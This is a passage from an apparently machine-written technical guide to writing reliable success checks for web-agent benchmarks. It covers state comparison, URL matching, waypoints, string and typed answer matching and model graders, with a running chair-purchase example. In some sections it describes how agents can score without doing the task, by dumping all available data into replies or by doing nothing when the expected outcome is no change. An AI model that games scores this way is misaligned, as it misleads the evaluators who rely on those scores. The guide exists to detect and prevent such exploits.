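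Another way to check everything is to store a complete correct final state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 507 business workflows, compares the final data with such a "golden state" and reports the fields that differ. In a retail return task, this catches a refund on the wrong order and a duplicate support ticket. The method works well when the task has one correct result. If an agent may choose its own wording for a ticket, the evaluation's author has to exempt that field or have a model judge it.

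On a real website, just opening a product page can add to a view counter, update a list of recently viewed products and write a session record. If the check compared everything and counted these changes as side effects, every run would fail. The author can find the affected tables by opening the relevant pages, taking no other action, and noting which tables change. A reasonable compromise is to ignore those tables and compare the rest. The ignored list should stay short, since the check will miss any damage in those tables.

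Some side effects don't appear in the ordinary records. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares user roles, permissions and settings, including how long the database keeps data before deleting it. Before testing any agents, the researchers injected known damage into each database to confirm that the comparison detected it. An evaluation on a shopping site can check less, but it should at least cover the user's addresses, password and saved payment methods. An agent rarely needs to change these for an ordinary purchase, and an attacker would want to change them.

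Testers also have to decide which side effects should fail the task. A second order or a deleted address clearly should. A stray entry on the shop's "compare products" list may not matter to the user, so counting it separately as a side effect is fairer. A single pass rate would hide the difference between a stray entry and an unwanted purchase.

### Starting state, resets and timing

A correct comparison can still give the wrong score if the site wasn't in the expected state or if the test program read it at the wrong moment.

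The comparison above counts only additions, so an idle agent gets no credit for a chair that was already on the wish list. Without the guard at the top, though, the comparison would also fail an agent that saw the chair there and sensibly left it alone. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes repairs to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, includes a similar case. The task was to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was already unavailable, and it wasn't clear whether an agent should report success or say the task was impossible. Changing the starting state is better than guessing which answer to reward.

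Missing resets are a common cause of such states. The comparison helps here too, because an order left over from an earlier task appears in both snapshots and cancels out. But leftover changes can also alter the task itself. If an agent posted a one-star review of the chair during an earlier task, the chair's average rating might fall below four stars, and a different chair would become the right answer. The annotator's product number would then be wrong, and comparing wish lists wouldn't reveal the error. Running tasks in strict sequence, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did with all 812 WebArena tasks in *ColorBrowserAgent*, stops simultaneous runs from interfering with each other but doesn't by itself undo what earlier runs changed.

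Parallel runs cause a different problem if they share a site and an account. Suppose one agent is working on the chair task while another adds a lamp to the same wish list. The comparison then shows two additions, and the first agent fails for something it didn't do. In the forum example, "the latest post" may come from another run. Giving each run its own account helps with wish lists but not with data that everyone sees, such as reviews and forum posts.

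The safe solution is to give each run its own copy of the site. XLANG Lab runs up to 50 separate environments at once on rented servers, which cut the time for a full evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes. But copies of large sites need a lot of storage. The original GitLab site alone takes up more than 100 GB, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*. Copying is easier with REAL, which keeps the user's data in browser storage, so a fresh browser profile provides a fresh copy.

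Changes can also take time to reach the database. An agent may click "Add to Wish List" and stop while the server is still processing the request. A check that reads the list too early records a false negative. Other actions, such as copying a large repository on a code-hosting site, take longer. It is better to wait until two or three successive readings agree, with a time limit, and then apply the check once. Repeating the check until it passes can miss side effects, because it might pass when the chair appears on the list, a moment before an unwanted order arrives.

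Unsaved changes can cause a page selector to pass a run that should fail. If an agent types a new address into a form but never presses "Save", the open page shows the new address while the database still holds the old one. Reloading the page before reading it prevents this error.

A badly timed setup step can make a task impossible before the agent takes its first step. In one OSWorld task, the user wants a screenshot inserted at the cursor, so the setup script opens a document and presses the down key eight times. If the word processor hasn't finished loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place and the agent can't succeed. On some machines, the program took a minute to start the first time. XLANG Lab rewrote its file-opening functions so that the script waits for them to finish.

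Page redesigns mostly affect live websites, because a self-hosted copy changes only when someone upgrades it. XLANG Lab found many checks that no longer matched their pages, and replaced some of them with checks on the page's URL. One site had removed the download button that a task depended on, so the task could not be completed even with a new check.

A broken selector can make a check fail every run or pass every run. WebArena's selector for the text of a forum post looks for an element named `submission__inner`. If developers rename that element, the selector finds nothing, and a check that the post contains a given phrase fails every run, which someone will probably notice. But a check that something is absent will pass. If the selector for wish-list items finds nothing, every run satisfies the condition "no other items on the list". The locator should therefore report an error when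 it can't find the part of the page it expects. ServiceNow's evaluator gives a run the status "error" when the evaluation itself breaks down, which keeps such runs separate from the agent's failures.

### Valid solutions the author did not foresee

Some false negatives occur because a check works as intended but its author defined success too narrowly. XLANG Lab spent over 400 working hours on four rounds of checking before it released OSWorld in 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and a team of about ten people took roughly two months to deal with them. Some of the problems involved tasks that agents had solved in legitimate ways the benchmark's developers hadn't considered.

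One task asked the agent to join two CSV files but didn't say whether to keep the second file's column names. Keeping them would leave a header in the middle of the table. Another task asked for a custom background in VS Code. It was labeled infeasible because the built-in settings weren't sufficient, but an agent could add one by installing an extension. A third asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which were separated by an empty line. Agents that selected both paragraphs together also changed the empty line, while those that selected them one at a time did not.

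XLANG Lab often responded by adding alternatives to the list of correct results and giving full marks for any match. This is simple and keeps the intent natural. It works when there are few enough alternatives for the author to list them all, as with the two ways of spacing the document. When a task involves several independent choices, the list grows quickly, and any correct result the author leaves out leads to a false negative.

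A check that tests for a property shared by all correct results doesn't need a list of them. For the spacing task, the check can look only at lines that contain text. For the CSV task, it can allow the header at most twice, remove every copy of it, and require the remaining rows to match those of the first file followed by those of the second. This covers every way of treating the header. XLANG Lab made similar changes elsewhere, such as accepting a range of colours and ignoring dollar signs that don't affect a spreadsheet's values. But a loose property can let bad results through. Accepting any roughly purple background is harmless, but a comparison that ignores all currency signs could accept euros in place of dollars.

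Sometimes the results differ in a way that matters to the user. Most programs will misread a table with a header in the middle, so a user who plans to sort the data would not consider both files equally good. Clarifying the instruction is better here than loosening the check, and adding "keep one header row" is enough. XLANG Lab also added restrictions such as "using only built-in features", which would make the VS Code task infeasible, as intended. This repair is less convincing, because a user who wants a new background probably doesn't care whether it comes from an extension. The restriction does more to preserve the benchmark's expected answer than to serve the user. Marking the task as feasible and checking the background would be fairer, but more work.

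XLANG Lab changed evaluators wherever it could and reworded tasks only when necessary, to keep scores comparable over time. Changing the evaluator also saves work, because testers who have saved the final states can apply the corrected check to old runs instead of running every agent again, as they must when a task is reworded.

The chair task could need any of these repairs. If the shop sells the chair in black and grey under separate product numbers, the author can list both numbers. If it comes in thirty colours, it is easier to check whether the item belongs to their shared parent product. If the grey version costs $10 more, it is not the cheapest, so the check should accept only the colours at $129.00. The intent can stay the same in all three cases because "cheapest" already determines which colours are acceptable.

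## Checking where the agent navigated

Check 3 of the chair task requires the browser to end on the right chair's product page. For some intents, a check like this is almost the whole evaluation function. A user who types "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" wants to see a list of proposed code changes, so an agent that opens the list has completed the task. Zhou and colleagues check this by comparing the browser's final address with `gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`, where "byteblaze" is the user's account name.

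If the intent asks the agent to change something on the site, the final page is weaker evidence of success. Many shops send every customer to the same confirmation address after a purchase. An agent that reaches it has probably bought something, but the address doesn't show what. These tasks need a check on the site's stored data.

A URL doesn't always show whose data is on the page. In ServiceNow's practice task "Open my todos page", the expected path is `/dashboard/todos`, which is the same for every GitLab user. The check works only because the test program logs the agent in as the right user first.

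### Comparing two addresses

Consider this address for the chair:

`http://shop.test/office/chairs/ergo-chair.html?utm_source=newsletter#reviews`

An evaluation function that compares the agent's URL with the expected one as a single string would fail runs over differences that don't matter to the user. It is better to split the URL into parts and decide how to compare each one.

The host, here `shop.test`, identifies the site. A self-hosted shop may be at `localhost` for one tester and at an IP address for another. ServiceNow uses the placeholder `__SHOPPING__` in its checks, and each tester supplies the real host in a settings file. The check should compare the host itself, because a URL on a different site can also contain the shop's name.

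The path, `/office/chairs/ergo-chair.html`, usually identifies the page and should match in full. Removing a trailing slash from both addresses is normally safe, though the author should confirm that the site treats both forms the same way. Some software also puts encoded filters in the path, and ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* has a setting that decodes them before comparison.

The query is the part of the URL between the question mark and the `#`. The check should read its named values into a dictionary so that their order doesn't matter. In ServiceNow's example of a sales report, the check expects a `from` date and a `to` date, which it can compare as dates instead of text. It ignores `session_id` and `timestamp` because they change between visits. It should also ignore tracking parameters such as `utm_source`, which records where a visitor came from.

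Other parameters determine what the page shows. On the merge-request page, adding a parameter that sorts by date only changes the order, but adding `state=closed` could replace the open requests with closed ones. Zhou and colleagues' exact match rejects both addresses, while a check that looks only for the username accepts both. Whoever writes the check has to try the page's controls and list the harmless parameters. On a filtered list, an unfamiliar parameter should fail the check because it may be another filter. On a product page, an unfamiliar parameter rarely changes which product appears, so ignoring the whole query is reasonable.

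The fragment, `#reviews`, usually just scrolls the page, so the check can drop it. But some web applications use the fragment to choose which page to show, and in those cases the check must keep it.

The check should read the address after any redirects have finished. An agent that follows an old link has still arrived if the shop forwards it to the chair's current page, but a redirect can also lead to a login page. The check should also read the server's status code, because a correct-looking address can return an error. ServiceNow's evaluator requires 200, the code for a normal response, unless the author specifies another.

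Live websites can redirect visitors based on their location. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing agents on live sites, ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from servers in three countries. The agent completed 21.2% of tasks from Singapore, 16.5% from the United States and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. Redirects may explain part of the low British figure, since an agent sent to a site's British address would fail a check that expects the American one.

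An agent may also have several tabs open. If the task is worded "show me", the page should be in the front tab. If it is worded "leave its product page open", a user would probably accept the chair in one tab and the wish list in another. But if the check accepts any tab, an agent can pass by opening the page of every chair in the shop, so the check should also require that no tab shows a different chair.

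### One chair at two addresses

WebArena's shop runs on Magento, which can give one product page several addresses. Adobe's *Catalog and product URLs* describes a setting that causes this by adding the product's category to its path. Suppose the shop in the running example uses this setting. An agent that searches for the chair might reach its page at `/ergo-chair.html`, and one that uses the category menu might reach the same page at `/office/chairs/ergo-chair.html`.

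An annotator who found the chair by searching would record the short address. A strict check that requires exactly this address then fails an agent that reached the chair through the menu. The annotator might switch to a loose check that passes any address containing "ergo-chair", but this also passes a search page where the agent only typed the chair's name. The last column of the table shows a rule that handles both problems.

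| Final address on the shop's host | Correct result | Strict | Loose | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/ergo-chair.html` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `/office/chairs/ergo-chair.html` | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `/ergo-chair.html?utm_source=newsletter` | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `/catalogsearch/result/?q=ergo-chair` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `/ergo-chair-cover.html` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

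In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
ACCEPTED = ["/ergo-chair.html",
            "/office/chairs/ergo-chair.html"]

wait until redirects have finished
host, path, query, fragment = split(address of the front tab)

pass if  host is one of the shop's hosts
    and  path, without any trailing slash, is in ACCEPTED
    and  the page's status code is 200
```

The rule ignores the query and the fragment. Listing the paths works well for a page with two addresses, but a chair listed in ten categories might have eleven addresses. The author could instead accept any path whose last part is `ergo-chair.html`, after confirming that no other page on the site has a path ending that way.

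The check can also use the canonical tag, a line in the page's code that gives search engines the page's preferred address. If the shop adds this tag to its product pages, the check can compare the tag's value and doesn't need a list of addresses, but it has to read the page as well as its address.

### Checking steps along the way

The final page may not show whether the agent did everything the user asked. A tester can often find out from the stored data on a self-hosted site, but can't read that data on the live web. Pan and colleagues therefore check key nodes, the intermediate steps that every successful route must include. For the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes, they define three: opening the page of upcoming movies, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity. The agent may filter and sort in either order.

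The check for a key node can read one of three things: the page's address, the position in the page of the element the agent used, or the text in that element. An exact match requires the expected value, and an include match requires the reference text to appear somewhere in it. A semantic match asks a language model to judge the meaning. Positions allow only exact matching. Pan and colleagues give these examples:

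| Task | What the check reads | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find parking with free wi-fi on Yelp | The address's `attrs` parameter | Includes "WiFi.free" |
| Add all extra content for the game Dota 2 to the cart on Steam | The position of the element the agent used | Exactly matches the purchase button |
| Find a large Uniqlo store in Washington with certain departments | The text in a page element | A model judges whether the search is for Washington, D.C. |

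Annotators first decide whether a step is necessary, then whether the URL shows its result. If it does, they check the URL, because a redesign can easily move or rename a button. Otherwise they check the element. But as the Steam example shows, clicking the right button doesn't prove that the content was added to the cart, since the site may have returned an error.

The agent earns one point, called a step score, for each key node it passes. The completion rate is the share of possible points the agent earned. The agent gets the task score only if it passes every key node. The best agent in the study, built on GPT-4, had a completion rate of 48.8% and finished 23.1% of tasks. Pan and colleagues also divide the number of actions by the points earned to get an efficiency score, where lower is better. An agent that takes twelve actions to earn four points has an efficiency score of 3.

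Passing the final key node was enough to show success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. The other 58 needed intermediate checks because an agent could pass the last check without having completed the task.

### When a waypoint penalizes a valid route

A waypoint is a page or action that a check requires on the way to the goal. Requiring one produces false negatives if the agent can succeed without it, and some key nodes can be avoided even though their definition says they can't. On Rotten Tomatoes, for example, an agent could find the adventure films by reading the list of upcoming movies instead of using the genre filter. Requiring the agent to sort by popularity is also questionable, because the user asked for top-rated movies, and a popular movie may have poor reviews.

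Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may miss valid routes, which would penalize correct runs. To reduce this risk, two people reviewed each annotation, and the team dropped 142 of 780 candidate tasks that were ambiguous or had key nodes that were hard to define. But the remaining tasks have an average of 4.5 key nodes, and one wrongly chosen node is enough to fail a correct run.

In the chair task, an agent can find the cheapest chair by sorting the results by price or by comparing prices in an unsorted list, so the evaluation function shouldn't require a visit to the sorted results page. To check whether a waypoint like this page is necessary, an author can try completing the task without it. If this works, the waypoint shouldn't affect the task score, though it can still help diagnose where agents get stuck.

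A visit to an intermediate page should count toward the score if the user asked for it. If the intent is "read the assembly instructions before choosing a chair", an agent that never opens the instructions has ignored part of the request. But opening the page doesn't prove that the agent used the instructions.

### Scoring a run from recorded requests

WebArena-Verified's network checks also cover navigation. They read a recording of the browser's requests, saved as an HTTP Archive, a standard file format that includes each request's headers. The evaluator recognizes page loads by two headers that browsers attach to them, so it can ignore requests for images and scripts. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that navigate or change something typically need a network check, while tasks that only retrieve information may not.

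In ServiceNow's example, the agent has to open the product page for item 123. The recording contains three page loads: the home page, a search for "item" and the product page. The run passes the check because the last page load has the expected address and a status of 200.

You can score a run without starting the site, using the saved files of the agent's response and the recording. ServiceNow also stores checksums of the evaluator's code and the task data with each result. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can compare checksums to tell whether two agents were scored with the same version of the checks.

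One ServiceNow page describes the setting `last_event_only` as checking the most recent event, but the page for ServiceNow's evaluator describes it as checking the most recent *matching* event. In the chair task, this difference can change the result. Magento normally opens the wish list as soon as a customer adds an item, so an agent that stops there has left the wrong page open. The run correctly fails if the check reads the last page load, but it wrongly passes if the check searches for the last load that matches the chair's address, because the agent visited the product page earlier. An author can find out which happens by scoring a recording of this mistake.

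The last page load may also differ from the page on the screen. Switching tabs doesn't send a request. When an agent clicks "Back", the browser may restore the previous page from memory. Some sites also use JavaScript to change the page and its address without loading a new document. Saving the front tab's address with the recording at the end of the run solves these problems and still allows offline scoring.

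ServiceNow's product-page example contains a waypoint as well. It requires the agent to have come from the search page, as recorded in the product page's `Referer` header. An agent fails this condition if it uses the category menu or enters the product's address directly, which is an ordinary action in WebArena. Since the task was only to reach the product page, the check would be better without this condition.

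### Comparing browser agents with API agents

Some agents finish a task without opening the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* presents Baya, an agent that writes a complete program before it sees the site's content and then runs the program through an API. Some of the API's functions operate a browser in the background, but the benchmark doesn't record that browser, so a network check would miss Baya's work.

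Outcome checks solve this for tasks that change something or require an answer, but not for tasks that only require reaching a page. The study therefore turned navigation tasks into questions. For each task, a person found information that appeared only on the destination page, and the agent had to return it. In the chair task, a product number might work if the shop displays it only on the product page, but the price wouldn't because it also appears in search results.

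The new check, which looks for expected text in the agent's response, is a reasonable substitute for an agent that has no browser window to leave open, but it changes the task. A user who asked to see a list of merge requests would not be satisfied with one line from it. A browser agent can also open the right page and still fail the new check because it didn't report the expected text. The study reduces this risk by giving browser agents credit if they pass either the new check or WebArena-Verified's network check.

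Browser agents therefore had two ways to pass, while Baya had only one. Baya still completed more of the 581 tasks, averaging 77.8% across three models. An agent that chose each action step by step and could use both browser and API averaged 66.7%, and a similar agent with only a browser averaged 55.1%. The extra way to pass favored the browser agents, so it can't explain Baya's lead.

Baya's lead over the better step-by-step agent was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 points, or 14 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna. A small number of badly converted checks could therefore change which agent scores higher with GPT-5.6 Luna.

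## Matching the submitted answer by rule

Checks 4 and 5 of the chair task require the agent's answer to give the price as $129.00 and the delivery time as 3 to 5 business days. WebArena has three ways to compare a submitted answer with the reference answer. Two apply fixed rules to the text, and the third, fuzzy matching, uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A fixed rule takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it compares characters rather than meaning, which is what the user cares about.

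### Exact matching and required phrases

Exact matching, which WebArena calls `exact_match`, passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. Zhou and colleagues meant it for questions whose answers have a standard form. Their example asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations in the shop's history. The reference is "Samantha Jones", so the answer "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails by this definition.

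Required-phrase matching, or `must_include`, passes any answer that contains the reference. It is for unordered lists and for answers where a few key facts matter more than the wording. For example, an agent may have to find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The evaluation function checks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" separately. The agent can give them in either order and in any sentence, but it fails if it gives only the name.

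Checking for required phrases is weak because it ignores the rest of the answer. "Sean Miller's address is not sean@gmail.com" passes, and so does an answer that gives his address as "notsean@gmail.com", because the wrong address contains the correct one.

### One price under three rules

The author of the chair task could require the answer to be exactly "$129.00", or require it to contain "$129.00". The author could also shorten the required phrase to "129" so that more wordings pass. Here is how the three rules score five possible answers to the question about the price:

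| Submitted answer | Correct result | Exactly "$129.00" | Contains "$129.00" | Contains "129" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$129.00" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "129 dollars" | Pass | Fail (false negative) | Fail (false negative) | Pass |
| "It costs $129.00" | Pass | Fail (false negative) | Pass | Pass |
| "$1129.00" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass (false positive) |
| A list of every price on the page | Fail | Fail | Pass (false positive) | Pass (false positive) |

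Each rule gets two of the five answers wrong. The exact rule produces two false negatives, the shortest phrase produces two false positives, and the longer phrase produces one of each.

This follows from how the rules relate to each other. Let $A$ be the set of answers a rule accepts and $C$ the set of correct answers. The false negatives are then $C \setminus A$ and the false positives $A \setminus C$. Every answer that passes the exact rule also passes the longer phrase, and every answer that passes the longer phrase also passes the shorter one:

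$$A_{\text{exact}} \subset A_{\text{long phrase}} \subset A_{\text{short phrase}}$$

Enlarging $A$ may remove false negatives and add false positives, but it can't add false negatives or remove false positives, so loosening a rule can't reduce both kinds of error.

Which error matters more depends on what agents write. Agents often answer in full sentences and seldom list every price in a shop, so on ordinary runs, checking for the phrase "$129.00" probably produces fewer mistakes than requiring an exact match. This could change if developers train an agent on the benchmark's scores, because training would reward any habit that raises the score, including long answers that mention every candidate.

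Some matching errors can be fixed within these rules. A pattern that forbids a digit directly before "129" rejects "$1129.00" but still accepts "129 dollars". The evaluation's author can also list alternative phrasings. According to OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the documentation of a program that scores runs with WebArena's checks, required-phrase matching accepts several versions of a phrase joined by "OR".

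Inspect, the model evaluation library from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a numeric comparison that removes currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing the numbers. By default, it looks for the number at the end of the answer, so a list of prices should pass only if the right price comes last, but an answer that gives the correct price and then the delivery time would fail. Removing the symbols also makes "€129.00" equal to "$129.00", which is harmless only if the shop never shows prices in euros.

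Short references are the riskiest to use as required phrases. If the delivery time is "3 to 5 business days" and the required phrase is only "5", an answer of "15 business days" would pass, and so would one that gave only a price of $125.00. Requiring the full phrase avoids this but rejects "3–5 business days".

### Passing by listing answers

Zhu and colleagues tested how well an agent can score by listing everything in its reply. They used tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which an idle agent passes many airline tasks. Its evaluation function checks the database and, on some tasks, also requires certain text in the agent's reply. This text can be as short as "4".

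Their test agent replied to every request with all the data it had access to. Like an idle agent, it passes the state check whenever the correct outcome is no change, but its reply also contains any required text that appears in the data. They then compared this agent with one that does nothing:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed (%) | Retail tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38 | 6.0 |
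| Outputs all the data | 40 | 9.6 |
| Gain from listing | 2 | 3.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that listing answers leads to a 40% overestimate, but most of that comes from tasks that an agent also passes by doing nothing. The gain in the last row comes from required phrases, and it equals the share of tasks in which Zhu and colleagues found that the required answer was text copied from the database. This flaw affects few tau-bench tasks.

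WebArena could be more exposed because it uses required phrases more often. An agent on the chair task could paste the whole text of the right product page into its answer and pass both response checks. This is a smaller shortcut than dumping a database, because the agent must still find the page. But the user asked for two facts and would have to search for them in a page of text.

In their checklist for benchmark developers, Zhu and colleagues recommend that a required-phrase rule handle negating words like "not", reject answers that list every possibility, and use reference answers that are hard to guess. They found that WebArena's checks met none of these conditions.

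### How often WebArena's rules are wrong

In *Surfer 2*, a report on H Company's computer-use agent, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) counted 176 WebArena tasks that check the answer for required phrases, about 22% of the 812 tasks, and 45 that check for an exact match. They concluded that neither rule was good enough and replaced both with a vote among five model graders.

In the best-known estimate of the error, Zhu and colleagues state in their introduction that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 5.2% because of problems with its string matching. If they mean percentage points, that is about 42 tasks, more than enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

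However, the evidence for this number is weak. In their findings, Zhu and colleagues give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it partly to WebArena's model grader. Their WebArena case study describes no experiment that would produce either figure, whereas their tau-bench case study names the agents they tested and gives their scores. The only example in the WebArena case study is also a mistake by the model grader. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, and the grader accepted 45 minutes plus 8 minutes.

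WebArena has a flaw that lets an empty reply pass its infeasible tasks, which are 4.4% of the total. This flaw alone could account for most of a 5.2% overestimate, though Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they included it. The 5.2% figure is safer to read as a rough upper estimate for all of WebArena's response checks than as a measurement of substring matching.

The estimate also covers only false positives, and the paper is inconsistent about false negatives. In the scorecard, Zhu and colleagues credit WebArena's exact matching with tolerating different wordings, but in the case study they criticize the same rule for not doing so. The criticism fits the definition better. False negatives can cause errors just as large. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores on mathematics problems by 5.3%.

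No matching rule can make up for a wrong reference answer. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 WebArena tasks, including one whose reference was "24 orders" when the right count was 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed under any of the rules above. Their agent scored 67.4% without the corrections and 69.6% with them. The gain amounts to far fewer than 71 tasks, partly because some of the corrections only fixed typos.

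*WebChoreArena* describes a case in WebArena where the task was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer was a sentence explaining why the site made this impossible. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. The task was feasible, so the reference answer was wrong, and a better rule for comparing text would not have helped the agent.

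### Comparing values instead of characters

WebArena-Verified replaces required phrases and model graders with what ServiceNow calls "data type-aware exact match". The agent submits its answer as JSON, with each value in a named field. The evaluator normalizes each value, converting it to a standard form for its type, and then checks whether the result equals the reference.

In ServiceNow's example, an agent reports monthly order counts for January to May 2023 but abbreviates the names of only the first two months. The evaluator converts "Jan" to "january" and the count 12 to 12.0, so the answer passes.

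Ordinary exact matching would reject this answer because of the abbreviations. A check for required phrases would pass an agent that swapped the counts for January and February, because its answer would still contain every month and every count (12, 7, 5, 9 and 5). The structured answer prevents this because it keeps each count with its month.

Typed comparison can therefore reduce both kinds of error. It accepts some correct answers that exact matching rejects, and it rejects some wrong answers that required-phrase matching accepts. The argument about nested rules doesn't apply because typed comparison compares something different from what the old rules compare, so it is neither a looser nor a stricter version of them.

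The author of an evaluation function has to decide which differences normalization should remove. ServiceNow's evaluator handles dates, currency, web addresses and map coordinates, among other types. For a shopping site, reasonable rules might look like this:

| Type | Treat as equal | Keep different |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "$129", "129.00 USD", "129 dollars" | "€129.00", "$1129.00" |
| Number | "1,129", "1129", "1129.0" | "112.9" |
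| Date | "5 March 2023", "2023-03-05" | "2023-05-03" |
| Name | "Sean Miller", "sean miller" | "Sean Millar" |
| Product number | "00129" with or without spaces around it | "129" |

Product numbers need their own type because a numeric comparison would drop leading zeros and could treat two different products as the same. An agent may also write a date as "03/05/2023", which means 5 March in some countries and 3 May in others. The evaluator can't tell which one the agent meant, so the intent has to specify the date format.

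Normalization code can have bugs. ServiceNow saves both the original answer and the normalized version with each result, so an author who sees an unexpected failure can check whether the agent gave a wrong answer or the evaluator normalized a correct answer incorrectly.

For the chair, the response check could be:

```
expected_price    = 129.00 US dollars
expected_delivery = from 3 to 5 business days

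answer = read the submitted text as JSON
if that fails:
    fail, and record "invalid JSON"

price    = read answer["price"] as one amount of money
delivery = read answer["delivery"] as one range of days
if either is missing or unreadable:
    fail, and record "wrong format"

pass if  price equals expected_price
    and  delivery equals expected_delivery
```

The five answers from the earlier table would now go into the price field:

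| Value in the price field | How the check reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "$129.00" | 129.00 US dollars | Pass |
| "129 dollars" | 129.00 US dollars | Pass |
| "It costs $129.00" | Not an amount | Fail |
| "$1129.00" | 1129.00 US dollars | Fail |
| A list of every price on the page | Not a single amount | Fail |

Only the third result is questionable. A person would accept the sentence, but the intent for this version of the task would require an amount. The check could instead search the sentence for an amount, but then it would also accept "It no longer costs $129.00".

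### Lists

Some intents ask for several values, such as the names of everyone who gave the chair one star. Let $E$ be the set of expected names and $G$ the set the agent gives. Required-phrase matching tests whether every expected name appears somewhere in the answer, which is roughly

$$E \subseteq G$$

An agent can satisfy this by naming every reviewer. A typed comparison should require

$$E = G$$

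so that one extra name fails the answer. This stops agents from passing by listing everything. It also means that the reference has to be complete, because a name the annotator missed would count as an extra name when a careful agent included it.

The task's intent determines whether the order of a list matters. For "list the one-star reviewers", the check should ignore order. For "list the five cheapest chairs, cheapest first", it should compare the lists position by position, but accept chairs with the same price in either order. A check that doesn't allow for ties will fail some agents only because of how they sorted the page.

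The check also needs a rule for repeated values. If the intent is to get the rating of each review, two five-star reviews should produce two fives, so the check has to count how often each value appears. If the intent is to find which customers wrote reviews, a customer with two reviews belongs on the list once. Listing that customer twice is a harmless mistake, so the check can remove duplicates before comparing.

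Extra fields are less of a problem than extra list items. If the agent adds a field called "note" to its answer about the chair, the check can ignore that field because it reads the price only from the price field.

### Does the required format change what the test measures?

The objection to a required format is that an agent can read the right price but fail for putting it in the wrong field. ServiceNow claims that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, but it gives no failure rate to support this.

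NorthCUA-Pro passes 73.9% of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, so at most 26.1% of its runs could have failed because of the format. The true share is probably much smaller, since agents can fail web tasks in many other ways.

The claim also answers only part of the objection. Both `{"price": "about $129"}` and `{"cost": 129}` are valid JSON, but they would fail the check above. An agent has to use the right field names, types and level of detail, and being able to write valid JSON is weak evidence that it will do all of this at the end of a long task.

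A format instruction, such as an extra sentence about JSON, might also affect how the agent browses. Andreux and colleagues report that small changes in prompt wording moved their agent's accuracy by 5–10%. They don't say which changes, and the effect may be peculiar to their system.

Testers can measure how much the answer format affects the score by recording why each response check failed. The pseudocode above separates invalid JSON and wrong formats from wrong values. If an agent fails 30 runs of the chair task and only two are format failures, the format matters little. If 15 are, half the failures come from how the agent fills in fields.

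A simpler instruction is enough for some tasks. WebChoreArena keeps WebArena's text rules, but when it uses exact matching, it tells the agent to "Provide only the answer without any additional words." This suits many of its tasks, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts, where the answer is one number. It wouldn't be enough for the chair task, because the answer has two parts and the agent could still write each in several ways.

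## Matching the submitted answer with a language model

A fixed rule accepts "three to five working days" only if its author anticipated that wording. Fuzzy matching (`fuzzy_match` in WebArena) uses a language model, which can recognize wordings that nobody listed. However, the model can also accept a wrong answer, and it may judge the same answer differently from one run to the next.

### What the grader sees

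Zhou and colleagues prompt the model to help a teacher grade a student's answer, and tell it that the student may phrase things differently. The prompt then gives the question (the task's intent), the reference answer and the submitted answer, with a note that "N/A" means the task can't be done. The model has to conclude with "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". "Correct" scores 1, and the other two score 0.

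The "partially correct" verdict never earns points, but it may make the grader stricter. With only two verdicts, the model would have to label an incomplete answer either "correct" or "incorrect". The program that reads the verdict can't just search for the word "correct", because "incorrect" and "partially correct" also contain it.

The grader has no access to the website. It can't check whether the reference answer is right, or whether the agent found or guessed its answer.

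In the chair task, the reference for the delivery time is "3 to 5 business days". A careful person might grade some possible answers like this:

| Submitted answer | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "3–5 business days" | Correct | 1 |
| "Between three and five working days" | Correct | 1 |
| "Up to 5 business days" | Partially correct | 0 |
| "5 to 7 business days" | Incorrect | 0 |
| "3 to 5 days" | Debatable | 0 or 1 |

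The last answer is the hardest to grade. A user who orders on a Thursday and reads "3 to 5 days" will expect the chair by Tuesday, but it may not come until the following Thursday. The task's author should decide whether this difference matters and state the decision in the prompt. Otherwise the grade depends on the model and may change from one version to another.

### How well the original grader was tested

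Zhou and colleagues used the model gpt-4-0613 and checked 40 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 39, or 97.5%. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement could be quite a bit lower. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that behaves well near 100%, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 39/40$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for the grader's agreement rate runs from about 87% to 99.6%. WebArena used fuzzy matching on 82 tasks, so the grader might misjudge anywhere from almost none to about 11 of them. WebArena would have needed about 380 verdicts with no disagreements to raise the lower limit to 99%.

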